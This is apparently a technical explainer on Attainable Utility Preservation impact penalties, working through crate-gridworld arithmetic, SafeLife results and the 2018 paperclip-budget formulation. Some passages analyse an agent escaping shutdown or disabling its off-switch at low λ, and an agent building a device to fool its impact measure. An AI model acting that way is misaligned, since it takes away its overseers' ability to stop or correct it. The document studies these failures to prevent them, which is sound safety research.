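In the 2019 experiments, Turner and colleagues found that about five random rewards, rather than the default 30, were enough to reduce side effects in the grid with the crate. Larger sets reduced side effects further without making the agent worse at its task. They took this as evidence that attainable utilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, they argue, it would take an enormous number of random rewards to find one that happened to discourage side effects.

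Even fewer auxiliary rewards seemed to be enough in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues tried sets of one, two, four and eight in one task. With a single auxiliary reward, the agent earned 98% as much as an agent with no penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. Sets of four and eight did worse, which surprised them because larger sets had helped in the small grids. They offered no explanation and listed the result as an open question.

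This result is hard to interpret because of how they built the rewards. When they varied the size of the set, they kept the encoding at its default of one number. According to their description, the auxiliary reward is then the encoder's output, or at most that output multiplied by a constant. A set of eight would thus have contained eight copies of the same reward. Since the 2020 penalty is an average, exact Q-values for eight copies would give the same penalty as one, apart from a constant factor. If so, the poorer results came from that factor, from errors in the separately trained networks or from the training itself, and we can learn little from them about how many *different* rewards an agent needs.

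In the thesis, Turner limits how far a penalty averaged over *n* random rewards is likely to stray from the average over all possible draws. Multiplying all Q-values by 1 − γ keeps them between 0 and 1. For one action in one state, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, then gives

$$\Pr(\text{error}\ge\varepsilon)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The designers need about 185 rewards to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The bound guarantees only an error below about 0.25 with 30 rewards, and below about 0.61 with five. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger environment doesn't by itself require a larger sample. But the guarantee covers only one action in one state. The designers would need about 415 rewards to cover 100 state-action pairs at once with the same error and confidence.

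The bound therefore can't explain why five rewards were enough. It concerns the accuracy of the penalty, but an agent choosing between two actions mainly needs to know which has the larger penalty, and by roughly how much. Suppose the designers draw a random reward between 0 and 1 for each of the crate's three positions. Averaged over all draws, the penalty is about 0.33 for the slide and 2.26 for the shove, or 0.033 and 0.226 after multiplying by 1 − γ. An error of 0.61 would be larger than either scaled figure. But a single random reward still gives the shove the larger penalty about 80% of the time. The draws most likely to mislead the robot are those in which the corner has the highest reward of the three positions. The chance of this is one in three for a single draw, but only one in 243 for all of five independent draws.

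## The weight λ and what it multiplies

The weight λ determines how much primary reward the agent will give up to avoid a penalty whose size depends on the auxiliary set. It is an exchange rate between reward and changes in ability. At λ = 2, for example, an action with a scaled penalty of 0.1 is better than doing nothing only if it earns more than 0.2 in primary reward.

### Three ranges of λ

We can treat the crate example as a single paid choice. With the crate at M, the robot makes one move, collects the primary reward for it and does nothing from then on. Shoving the crate into the corner earns 1 and sliding it left earns 0.9. The auxiliary set again contains the mark, bay and corner rewards, so SCALE is 26.2 and the raw penalties of 18 and 2.61 become 0.687 and 0.0996. The robot then compares

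$$R_{\text{AUP}}(\text{corner})=1-0.687\lambda,\qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(\text{left})=0.9-0.0996\lambda,\qquad R_{\text{AUP}}(\varnothing)=0$$

- If λ is below about 0.17, the robot shoves the crate into the corner.
- If λ is between about 0.17 and 9.03, it slides the crate into the bay.
- If λ is above about 9.03, it does nothing.

Each threshold for λ is the extra reward divided by the extra scaled penalty. Shoving the crate instead of sliding it earns 0.1 more reward and adds 0.587 to the scaled penalty, so the robot prefers shoving only while λ is below 0.17. Sliding the crate instead of idling earns 0.9 more reward and adds 0.0996 to the scaled penalty, so the robot prefers sliding to idling only while λ is below 9.03.

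The 2019 formula also limits the penalty for doing damage. If no auxiliary reward is ever negative, an action can't lower a Q-value by more than the Q-value of doing nothing, so the total decrease is at most SCALE. An action that destroyed every ability the agent had would get a scaled penalty of 1, and any primary reward above λ would outweigh it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), an early proposal to subtract a weighted impact penalty from an AI's goal, Armstrong and Levinstein tried to prevent this kind of trade by recommending a goal with a maximum score that the AI can easily come close to, so that it never has a huge gain to outweigh a huge impact.

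### The same λ in a different formula

In 2020, Turner and colleagues replaced the sum over the auxiliary set with a mean and dropped SCALE. In the crate example, this makes the penalties 6 for the shove and 0.87 for the slide, and the robot slides the crate if λ is between about 0.0195 and 1.03. To interpret a value of λ, we therefore need to know which formula it is used in. At λ = 5, the robot slides the crate under the 2019 formula and does nothing under the 2020 formula. At λ = 0.1, it jams the crate under the 2019 formula and slides it under the 2020 formula.

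The purpose of SCALE was to make λ less dependent on arbitrary choices. If designers multiply a reward function by a positive number, or add the same number to the reward for every step, the best policy for that reward stays the same. Ideally, AUP's penalty would stay the same too. In 2019, Turner and colleagues worked out what happens when designers replace every auxiliary reward *R*ᵢ with *cR*ᵢ + *b*, where *c* is positive:

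$$Q_i'(s,a)=c\,Q_i(s,a)+\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The term with *b* is the same for every action, so it cancels when we subtract the Q-value of doing nothing. The penalty is therefore multiplied by *c* and doesn't depend on *b*. The same λ has the same effect only if SCALE changes in the same way.

When SCALE is the sum of the no-op's Q-values, multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same positive number doesn't change the robot's behavior. Doubling all three crate rewards, for example, doubles both the penalties and SCALE. But adding 1 to each reward raises every Q-value by 10 and SCALE from 26.2 to 56.2, while the penalties stay at 2.61 and 18. The lower threshold for λ then rises from 0.17 to about 0.365. A robot with λ = 0.25 therefore switches from sliding the crate to shoving it into the corner, even though the best way to pursue each auxiliary reward is the same.

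Turner and colleagues also let designers use the penalty of some mild action as SCALE. The term with *b* then cancels in SCALE as well, so *R*_AUP doesn't change. If the slide is the mild action, its scaled penalty is 1, the penalty for the shove is 6.9, and λ is the amount of primary reward that would exactly offset one slide. The table shows the lower threshold, below which the robot jams the crate.

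| Formula | Original rewards | All doubled | 1 added to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, divided by the no-op's Q-values | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.365 |
| Sum, divided by the penalty for the slide | 0.0170 | 0.0170 | 0.0170 |
| Mean, with no SCALE | 0.0195 | 0.0097 | 0.0195 |

The mild action must have a positive penalty in every state, which can be hard to arrange. For example, a robot can't slide a crate that is stuck in the corner, so the designers would need another standard for that state. The result also requires the same *c* for every auxiliary reward.

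The primary reward has units too. Turner and colleagues show that if designers multiply the primary reward by *c*, they must also multiply λ by *c* to keep the same behavior. If the robot's rewards were 100 and 90 instead of 1 and 0.9, the thresholds would rise to about 17 and 903, and a designer who left λ at 1 would get a jammed crate.

### SCALE depends on the state

The formula divides by SCALE(*s*), so the same loss or gain counts for more in a state where the agent can attain less. This can have the odd effect of penalizing the robot most for recovering its abilities when it has lost most of them. Once the crate is in the corner, the Q-values of doing nothing add up to only 10, so the raw penalty of 15.39 for taking the mechanic's lever becomes 1.54 after scaling. That is more than twice the penalty of 0.687 for jamming the crate.

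But the same division makes the robot accept shutdown at much lower values of λ. When the robot can roll away from the supervisor at the last moment, SCALE is only 1, so the scaled penalty is 25.2, and the robot escapes only if λ is below about 0.035. Every λ that makes it slide the crate also makes it accept shutdown. Under the 2020 formula, the penalty for escaping is 8.4, and the robot escapes if λ is below about 0.088. With λ = 0.05, it would slide the crate carefully into the bay on an ordinary day but still escape when the supervisor came to shut it down. The SafeLife experiments used this formula but had no off-switch, so they couldn't reveal this behavior.

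### λ as a belief about the reward

Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses the designers' beliefs about how far the primary reward *R* might be misspecified. Designers who trust *R* completely can set λ to 0. Those who suspect it leaves out something important can choose a higher λ, so that the agent needs more reward to justify the same change in its abilities.

This helps explain why a designer would want a positive λ, but not which value to choose. Adding 1 to the auxiliary rewards raised the lower threshold from 0.17 to 0.365, though it gave no reason to trust *R* less. The right λ also depends on how much extra reward the harmful action yields, which has little to do with how likely *R* is to be wrong.

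Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, offer two other interpretations. One comes from Bayesian statistics, which revises prior beliefs in light of evidence. The penalty represents prior knowledge about how to behave, and λ controls how far the agent may move away from it. The other treats λ as the *Lagrange multiplier* of a constraint, which is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit used of some limited quantity. Instead of choosing λ, designers could limit the penalty and let the agent maximize primary reward within that limit, as they did with the impact budget in the 2018 version of AUP. In the crate example, any limit on the scaled penalty between 0.0996 and 0.687 makes the robot slide the crate, as does any λ between 0.17 and 9.03.

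A limit on the raw penalty can sometimes work when no value of λ does. When the corner reward was the only auxiliary reward, the raw penalties were 0.81 for the slide and 0.9 for the shove, and no λ made the robot slide. A limit of 0.85 would make it slide, because it rules out the shove and leaves the slide as the best remaining action. But the designers would have to know that the limit belongs between two such similar numbers, and they couldn't tell from the penalties that one action is much worse than the other.

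The weight has a more exact meaning in the game that Turner and colleagues analyzed in 2022. It equals *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the human reveals the true reward at each step. If designers know only that they expect to correct the agent after *t* steps on average, Turner and colleagues recommend setting *p* to 1/*t*, because the resulting distribution of waiting times requires the fewest assumptions beyond that average. The weight is then 1/(*t* − 1), which is 0.1 for an expected wait of 11 steps and 0.01 for 101 steps.

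In this game, the weight represents how soon a correction is likely to come. Doubts about the reward enter separately, through the probabilities the designers give to different reward functions. The weight doesn't carry over directly to AUP, because the game penalizes a lost ability at every step until the correction, while AUP penalizes it once, when the agent causes the loss. For example, with γ = 0.9 and an expected wait of 11 steps, the game's penalty for permanently losing one unit of attainable utility is 0.1 at every step. Discounted for time and for the chance that the correction has already come, these penalties add up to 0.55.

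### Penalties over many steps

So far, the robot has earned its reward with a single move. Most tasks take more moves, and the penalties add up. Suppose the robot must first drive to the crate, and each step of the drive has a scaled penalty of 0.02. If the other numbers stay the same, the range of λ that makes the robot slide the crate shrinks as the drive gets longer.

| Steps before the robot reaches the crate | Values of λ that make it slide the crate |
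|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 to 9.03 |
| 10 | 0.17 to 1.90 |
| 20 | 0.17 to 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| 40 | none |

The penalties for driving come first and count almost in full, while discounting shrinks the reward at the end. The lower threshold stays the same because the robot has to make the same drive whichever way it then moves the crate. With a drive of 40 steps, the robot jams the crate if λ is below about 0.07 and otherwise never sets out. A designer who tested λ = 1 would see the robot work well with a crate nearby but do nothing with the crate 20 steps away.

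In the gridworld experiments, a single step accounted for much of the total. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues therefore count the auxiliary Q-values of that last step as 0. The penalty is then the sum of the no-op's Q-values, which is exactly SCALE, so the scaled penalty is 1. Since the goal has a primary reward of 1, the agent gets

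$$R_{\text{AUP}}=1-\lambda$$

for reaching it. If λ is above 1, the agent does better by never finishing, whatever the layout of the grid and whichever random rewards the researchers drew. At their default λ of 0.67, it gets 0.33 for finishing. If we ignore discounting, the scaled penalties on the way to the goal can therefore add up to at most 0.33/0.67, or about 0.49, before the agent prefers to do nothing.

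This also explains why the model-free agent in the off-switch grid left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The agent had to disable the switch to reach the goal, and with λ above 1 it gained nothing by reaching it. The result therefore isn't evidence that a high λ makes the one-step penalty sensitive to shutdown.

If the episode ended on the rewarded move, the crate example would no longer work. Whether the robot slid or shoved the crate, its Q-values would be 1, 0 and 0, where the 1 is the mark reward for the present step. Both scaled penalties would be 25.2/26.2, or 0.96, so the shove would score 0.1 higher than the slide at every λ. AUP can protect the crate in Turner and colleagues' grid because the agent pushes it before reaching the goal, while the auxiliary Q-values still depend on where the crate is.

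### Values used in experiments

Turner and colleagues tested the model-free agent in the gridworlds with a range of λ values besides the default of 0.67. In the grid with the crate, the agent began to cause side effects when λ was small, as expected from the crate example.

For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised λ steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 while the agent trained on *R*_AUP. The agent could first learn the task with almost no penalty, and the growing penalty then gave it a reason to look for ways to earn the same reward with fewer side effects. If λ is too large, they explain, the agent doesn't have time to adapt its behavior and chooses ∅ to escape the penalty. A SafeLife agent that stands still may therefore have failed to learn a good policy, whereas the agent in the exact crate example idles only when no action is worth its penalty.

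They also tried final λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 in one of the easier SafeLife tasks. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher values. The 1 − λ argument doesn't explain this, since the 2020 formula has no SCALE to make the penalty for ending an episode equal to 1. For the same reason, the SafeLife agent's lower λ (0.1, compared with 0.67 for the gridworld agents) doesn't show that it was less cautious.

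The missing SCALE also makes two agents in the SafeLife experiments hard to compare. Turner and colleagues list a λ that rises to 0.1 for the main agent, but a λ of 0.001 for the agent whose auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of screen values. The second agent mostly did worse at avoiding side effects. Its auxiliary Q-values may have been large enough to make up for the smaller λ, but without knowing their size, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the auxiliary reward and how much from λ.

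Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, who created the game, had already tested several weights with a simpler side-effect penalty in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They evaluated agents ten times on each of 100 levels per task. Training with the penalty almost always reduced performance, and no weight was clearly best, because agents that did less damage also did less of the task.

AUP did not always reduce the agent's reward. In the task where new cells appear at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty, although it earned less than that agent in one of the other tasks. A penalty can't increase the primary reward of an agent that already follows the best policy for that reward. But these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have guided them toward the task. Designers therefore can't assume that λ = 0 gives the best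 task performance, or that any loss of performance is necessary for safety.

### Starting high and lowering λ

Without a formula for the right value, designers can start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its job. Turner and colleagues suggest this as a way to reduce the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the post that announced their 2019 results, reports experimental support for the equivalent procedure, in which designers raise the impact budget step by step.

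The procedure works well in the original crate example. If the designers start at λ = 20 and lower it by 1 at a time, the robot idles until λ reaches 9, then slides the crate into the bay. The designers see that the aisle is clear and stop lowering λ long before it reaches 0.17. The SafeLife schedule raised λ instead, to help an agent learn during training, when side effects did no real harm, whereas this procedure is meant to keep the agent from ever acting with too low a weight.

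Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure in 2015 and thought it didn't seem especially safe. They warned that designers might lower the weight a million times while the AI did nothing, then skip the safe range on the next step and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues point out that this can happen with any fixed step size. If the designers in the crate example started at λ = 100 and subtracted 10 each time, the robot would still be idle at λ = 10 and would jam the crate at λ = 0.

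Halving λ each time would avoid this, because the top of the safe range is about 53 times the bottom. But if the slide earned only 0.2, the safe range would be much narrower, from about 1.36 to 2.01. Designers who started at 10 and kept halving would then find the robot idle at 2.5 and jamming the crate at 1.25. If the slide earned less than 0.145, there would be no safe range. Designers would therefore need some idea of the penalties and rewards before choosing a step size, and would do better to try each new λ in a simulation first.

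Armstrong and Levinstein's deeper worry is that a powerful AI may have no safe range. If people notice that the AI has done anything useful, that knowledge could influence economic policy or the future development of AI, so every useful action might count as high-impact. This affects AUP less than a penalty on all changes to the future, because AUP counts only changes in what the agent itself could attain. But AUP can also lack a safe range when the auxiliary rewards don't distinguish the harmful action from the harmless one, as in the failure with the corner reward.

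Lindner and colleagues give a similar example with a different penalty. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases, whether oxygen or poison. At a high weight the plant shuts down, and at a lower one the AI may choose a reaction with a small amount of toxic waste over one with a larger amount of harmless waste. No choice of weight solves this, because the penalty ranks the two reactions in the wrong order.

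Even when a safe range exists, designers must be able to tell whether the agent is in it. Naiff and Goel note that an agent may know about long-term effects of its actions that the designers can't foresee. For instance, a robot that put the crate on the short belt would seem to have passed the test until the belt dropped the crate into the corner. They conclude that choosing the trade-off would remain an open problem even with a correct penalty.

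Naiff and Goel also compare choosing λ to an investor's choice between return and risk. An investor can reject any investment if another offers at least the same return for less risk, and designers could reject any plan if another earns at least as much reward with less impact. This would remove some bad plans without a value for λ. It removes nothing in the crate example, however, because reward and penalty both rise from idling to the slide to the shove. The designers still have to decide how much more impact to accept for an extra 0.1 of reward.

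Overman and Bayati (2026) write in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that AUP has no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target. They instead adjust a similar weight during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after safe ones.

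## How the definition changed between 2018 and 2020

The first version of AUP, in Turner's post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, had no λ. It gave the agent an impact budget measured in paperclips. The penalty covered every goal that a computer program can describe, and the agent used it to score whole plans instead of single actions.

### Goals as functions of histories

The 2018 definition uses histories and utility functions instead of states and rewards. At each time step *t*, the agent takes an action *a*ₜ and then receives an observation *o*ₜ. The *history* is the record of these actions and observations. A *utility function* *u* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a stretch of history. Unlike a reward for the crate's current position, it can therefore express goals that depend on the order of events, such as moving the crate into the bay and back exactly once.

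The agent also has a model *p*, which gives the probability of each observation after a given history and action. If we count the present step as step 0, the attainable utility for *u* after a history *h* and an action *a*₀ is an *m*-step *expectimax*:

$$Q_u(h\,a_0)=\mathbb{E}_{o_0}\Big[\max_{a_1}\mathbb{E}_{o_1}\Big[\cdots\max_{a_m}\mathbb{E}_{o_m}\big[u(a_0o_0\ldots a_mo_m)\big]\Big]\Big]$$

The name combines *expectation* and *maximum*. Each 𝔼 is an average over what the agent might see next, using the probabilities from *p*, and each maximum is over the agent's possible actions, given what it has seen. After *m* further actions, *u* gives the value of the result. Suppose *u* is 1 if the crate ends up in the bay and 0 otherwise, and the robot idles now with one action left (*m* = 1). With probability 0.7, it sees an open bay and slides the crate in, for a utility of 1. With probability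 0.3, it sees a pallet in the bay and gets 0, so the attainable utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The function *u* depends only on the history from *a*₀ onward. Turner wanted attainable utility to depend as little as possible on what the agent had already done. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Turner's post (published under the pseudonym TurnTrout) objected that utility should be able to depend on the whole history. For example, if the goal is to move the crate exactly once ever, a robot that has already moved it would be scored as if it hadn't.

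### Comparing a plan with the same plan cut short

The penalty for an action in a plan compares two histories. In one, the agent follows the plan until just before the action, then does nothing for the remaining steps. In the other, it also takes the action, then does nothing. Turner's example is a plan to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. The penalty for opening the door compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door, then doing nothing for two. The penalty for walking compares opening the door, then doing nothing for two steps, with opening the door and walking, then doing nothing for one.

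For each action, the agent adds up the differences in attainable utility at the end of the plan:

$$\text{Penalty}=\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}2^{-\ell(u)}\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\right]\right|$$

Here 𝒰 contains all computable utility functions, and ℓ(*u*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *u*. Each extra bit halves a utility function's weight, so the simplest functions count most. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the penalty between 0 and 1.

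If the agent idles until the end of the plan, the penalty includes delayed effects, as it does with a rollout. But some effects, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities, fade during the wait. Turner therefore suggested also calculating the penalty immediately after the action and using the larger value.

The wait also changed the agent's behavior in one of the 2018 test grids, where it had to reach a goal without running over a dog. Turner reports on TurnTrout that the agent held back until near the end of its plan. If it had entered the dog's path earlier, the calculation would have treated it as standing there for many idle steps, even though the full plan had it walk straight through.

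### A budget of paperclips

A sum over all computable goals has no natural unit, so Turner imagined a device that makes one paperclip on a signal, using a tiny amount of energy. The penalty for sending the signal is the *impact unit*. The designers choose a whole number *N*, and the agent scores a plan for its own utility function *u*ₐ as

$$u_A'(h)=u_A(h)-\sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_{t+k})}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

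The factor 1/(*N* · ImpactUnit) corresponds to λ/SCALE in the 2019 formula, so doubling *N* has the same effect as halving λ. Since utility never exceeds 1 and doing nothing scores at least 0, a plan with a total penalty of more than *N* units can't beat doing nothing. *N* therefore caps impact, but it also determines how much utility the agent loses for each unit of impact. With *N* = 10, each paperclip's worth of impact subtracts 0.1 from the agent's utility.

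The agent recalculates the unit at every step and uses the smallest non-zero value so far. It could still try to enlarge its budget by making paperclip production more disruptive, so any action it expects to raise the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, slightly more than it can gain from any goal. If the unit is 0, every action except ∅ gets this penalty and the agent stops.

A very small unit can also make the agent useless. Suppose a paperclip has a penalty of one millionth and *N* is 100, so the budget is 0.0001. If the agent could attain close to 1 under most goals while switched on, any action that changes the probability of shutdown by more than about 0.0001 would exceed the budget. Turner saw some benefit in this, because the agent would avoid anything people might disapprove of, but also listed the resulting noise as an open problem. A commenter on the post doubted that such an agent could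 do anything useful, since almost any action might make people slightly more likely to turn it off.

### Why past penalties count

With the score above, the agent considers only the penalties still to come. Suppose it expects that pressing a button will add 0.5 utility and incur a scaled penalty of 0.1, but the button doesn't work. The agent again expects a net gain of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from the next press, so it keeps pressing for as long as it expects the button to work.

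To fix this, Turner carries past penalties forward through an *epoch*, a fixed period such as 100 years. The agent subtracts them from any plan that contains an action, but not from an idle plan made up entirely of ∅, because subtracting the same amount from every plan would not change the agent's choice. After five failed presses, a sixth scores 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the agent stops.

The rule can also make an agent abandon a job halfway. Suppose the first half had a scaled penalty of 0.6, and finishing will earn a reward of 1 and add a penalty of 0.3. The score for continuing is 1 − 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the agent continues. If an accident raises the remaining penalty to 0.5, the score falls to −0.1 and the agent stops, even though the reward for finishing is still twice the remaining penalty.

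### The paint example

Turner worked through an example of the formula in which an agent stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. The agent can do nothing, enter the closet, or knock over the bucket, which paints a nearby square. Its goal is to have the square painted. The example replaces the infinite set of utilities with four, each with a weight of 1/4. *N* is 1 and the unit is 0.5.

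| Attainable utility | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Utility minus scaled penalty** | 0 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The agent paints the square and then does nothing. Entering the closet would use up the whole budget and earn nothing. If the agent's goal were to be in the closet, entering would still score 1 − 1 = 0, no better than doing nothing. With *N* = 2, it would score 1/2. The 2019 and 2020 formulas give the same scores as the table at λ = 2 if the attainable utilities stay the same.

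In another example with the same *N* and unit, the agent believes a human is 95% likely to shut it off. Disabling the off-switch has a penalty of 0.95, because in 95% of cases it raises every attainable utility from 0 to 1. The scaled penalty is 1.9, so no goal would justify disabling the switch. If the agent shuts itself off, the scaled penalty is 0.1, because this changes the outcome only in the other 5% of cases.

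We can score the crate in the same way. Let *m* be 3, and let three utilities, each with weight 1/3, equal 1 if the crate ends up on its mark, in the bay and in the corner, respectively. Whether the robot idles or slides the crate into the bay, it can still get the crate to any of the three positions in time, so the slide has no penalty and scores 0.8. After the shove, only the corner is attainable, so the penalty is 2/3 and the score is 1 − 4/3, or about −0.33. The robot slides the crate if *N* is 6 or less and shoves it if *N* is 7 or more.

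This result depends heavily on the horizon. If *m* is 1, the robot can't get the crate from the bay to the corner in time, and the penalty for the slide rises from 0 to 1/3. With these utilities, a delay is penalized only if it exceeds the horizon, and then it counts as a complete loss. Discounting in the later versions replaces this abrupt change with a small penalty for each step of delay.

### The theorem and its proof

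Turner wanted to show that an agent can't become better at achieving its own goal without changing how well it can achieve other goals. The theorem states that any action that changes the attainable utility for *u*ₐ, compared with doing nothing, also changes the attainable utility for at least one other function in 𝒰.

In the proof, Turner argues that an action that raises attainable *u*ₐ must make some high-scoring observation more likely. Other utility functions also give that observation a high score, so their attainable utility must rise too. The argument is similar when attainable *u*ₐ falls.

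A commenter on *Towards a New Impact Measure* found this unclear. The proof doesn't define "high-scoring", and an action that makes a good outcome more likely can also make a bad one more likely. Suppose *u* gives three outcomes scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. If doing nothing leads to them with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0, its expected score is 0.6. If an action changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the best outcome becomes more likely, but the expected score falls to 0.5.

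The commenter offered a simpler proof. Let *u* be 1 for every history that continues with action *a*, and 0 for every history that continues with ∅. Attainable utility is then 1 after *a* and 0 after ∅. If *u*ₐ is the same function as *u*, the proof can use *u*/2 as the second function.

This proof requires only that *a* differs from ∅, so the theorem holds even for an action that neither affects the world nor helps the agent. It also sets no minimum size for the change. If the shortest program for *u* is 100 bits long, *u* adds only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the penalty. Turner acknowledges that giving every helpful action some penalty isn't enough for safety.

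The theorem also doesn't quite match the penalty, because it directly guarantees a penalty only for the last action in a plan. For every earlier action, the agent calculates attainable utility after an idle wait. The part of the history that *u* evaluates then begins with ∅ in both cases, so the commenter's function gives both the same score.

### Three versions compared

Turner had borrowed the expectimax from AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent. According to a December 2018 follow-up on TurnTrout, he didn't consider its similarity to discounted Q-values until several months after the first formulation. If *u* is a discounted sum of rewards, the *m*-step expectimax is a Q-value that leaves out everything after the first *m* + 1 rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the missing part is at most γ^(*m*+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and *m* = 50, that is less than 0.05, where the maximum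 Q-value is 10.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain of the utilities | Stretches of action–observation history | States and actions | States |
| Auxiliary set | All computable utilities, weighted by 2^(−ℓ(*u*)) | Finite set, summed | Finite set, averaged; one learned reward in the main experiments |
| Comparison | Idle for the rest of the plan, with and without the action | One idle step; longer rollouts for planners | One idle step |
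| Normalizer | Penalty for making one paperclip | Sum of the no-op's Q-values, or the penalty for a mild action | None |
| Weight | 1/*N* | λ | λ |
| Past penalties | Carried forward within an epoch | Not carried forward | Not carried forward |

No computer can carry out the 2018 sum exactly, because the list of utilities is infinite and no general method finds the shortest program for each one. Even the 2018 experiments used a finite set, with one indicator function for each board state. A finite set makes the penalty computable, but Turner's theorem no longer applies, as the crushed crate showed. In 2018, Turner already expected a random set to be enough for advanced agents, because an agent with more power can achieve most goals more easily.

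The change from histories to states made it possible to store Q-values in a table and prove that they converge. But the state-based definition assumes that the agent can see everything about the present that affects the future. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues gave the agent only a 25 × 25 window of cells around its position. The 2018 definition handles such a partial view directly, since it refers only to what the agent observes.

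When the penalty compares an action with one idle step, an agent can learn it from experience without a model of the world. This change also removes the agent's reason to hold back until the end of a plan, as it did with the dog. However, the penalty can miss delayed effects. In 2019, Turner and colleagues made it count them again, but only for agents with a simulator.

The new normalizer made the paperclip device unnecessary, though one option still uses the same idea by dividing by the penalty for a mild action. The guaranteed cap on impact disappeared because primary rewards no longer have an upper limit of 1 and an agent that maximizes future reward ignores penalties it has already incurred. A 2019 or 2020 agent would keep pressing the broken button as long as it expected each press to earn more than its penalty.

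Turner's post also proposed a safeguard, *intent verification*, that the later definitions leave out. A clever agent might reduce its measured impact by building a device that shows it whatever observations a given goal rewards. Its attainable utilities would then stay the same while it pursued its real goal without limit. Intent verification gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Turner conjectured that, if actions are small enough, every such trick contains at least one step that fails this test. Agents in small grids can't build such devices, so the later experiments couldn't show whether the safeguard was needed.

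### From judging plans to training

The 2018 agent predicts where each plan would lead, scores the plans with the formula and takes the first action of the best plan. Turner argued that AUP would therefore make agents safer while they were still learning. An agent would avoid an action as soon as it realized that the consequences were large, even if nobody had told it that they were bad.

In the 2019 paper, the planners used *R*_AUP to compare possible futures and choose the best, while the model-free agent learned from the same formula as a reward. In Turner's account on AXRP, the repeated game behind that paper still involves a planner, which computes a policy from its goal.

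In SafeLife, the formula was only a training signal. Turner and colleagues trained a neural network with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected. After training, the network chooses actions from its observations without calculating a penalty. Turner and colleagues therefore warn that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training, whereas Turner had hoped the 2018 agent would avoid them.

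The crate example shows why the two uses can give different results. At λ = 1, the 2019 formula gave 0.70 for the slide, 0.31 for the shove and 0 for doing nothing. A planner compares these numbers and slides the crate on its first attempt. A network in training may have tried only the shove and doing nothing. The shove is then the best action it has found, so training makes the shove more likely. The penalty reduces the shove's reward from 1 to 0.31, but the network still learns to jam the crate unless it happens to try the slide often enough.

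Turner has since added a warning to the top of both 2018 posts on TurnTrout that they treat reward functions as specifying goals, which Turner calls a misconception. Turner writes that in many cases a reward works more like a learning rate for a single piece of experience. It determines how strongly that experience changes the network, and the network need not adopt the reward as a goal. A proof about the best policy for *R*_AUP remains correct, but only experiments can show how closely a trained network follows that policy.

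The 2020 results give limited evidence on this point. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the levels it had trained on. In a separate test with eight fixed levels, the AUP agent had a side-effect score of 2.19, compared with 4.25 for PPO without a penalty. When every episode used a new level, the scores were 3.93 and 5.04, so AUP's reduction in side effects fell from 48% to 22%. The limits of the one-number encoding may explain this, since a poorer encoding makes the penalty less accurate. The network may also have learned behavior that suited the eight levels, and the scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

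## How the penalty differs from penalizing changes in the world state

AUP compares two world states by what the agent could achieve from each. An older, more obvious approach, the *state-change penalty*, compares the states themselves and subtracts more reward the more they differ.

### Penalties on features of the world

For a state-change penalty, the designers choose *features*, functions φ₁, …, φ_N that each turn a state into a number, such as the position of the crate or the charge left in the battery. If Φ(*s*) is the list of these numbers for the actual state *s*, and Φ(*b*) is the list for a baseline state *b*, the penalty is a distance between the two lists:

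$$D(s,b)=\lVert\Phi(s)-\Phi(b)\rVert$$

The distance can be the sum of the differences, the largest difference, or some other combination of them. Naiff and Goel express Armstrong and Levinstein's early proposal with a formula of this kind.

Armstrong and Levinstein noted that every action rearranges atoms and that these changes spread, so an exact comparison of world states would make every action's impact look enormous. They suggested describing the world more coarsely, with millions or billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that made a few extra paperclips would leave almost all of these quantities alone, but an AI that took over the world's factories could hardly avoid disturbing many. The AI would only need to estimate how the quantities would change, so nobody would have to measure them. The designers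 would have to leave out anything tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use.

Their baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. If *X* is the event that the AI is switched on, and *V* is the list of all the quantities, one version of their penalty is

$$R=\max_{v}\left|P(V=v\mid X)-P(V=v\mid \text{not }X)\right|$$

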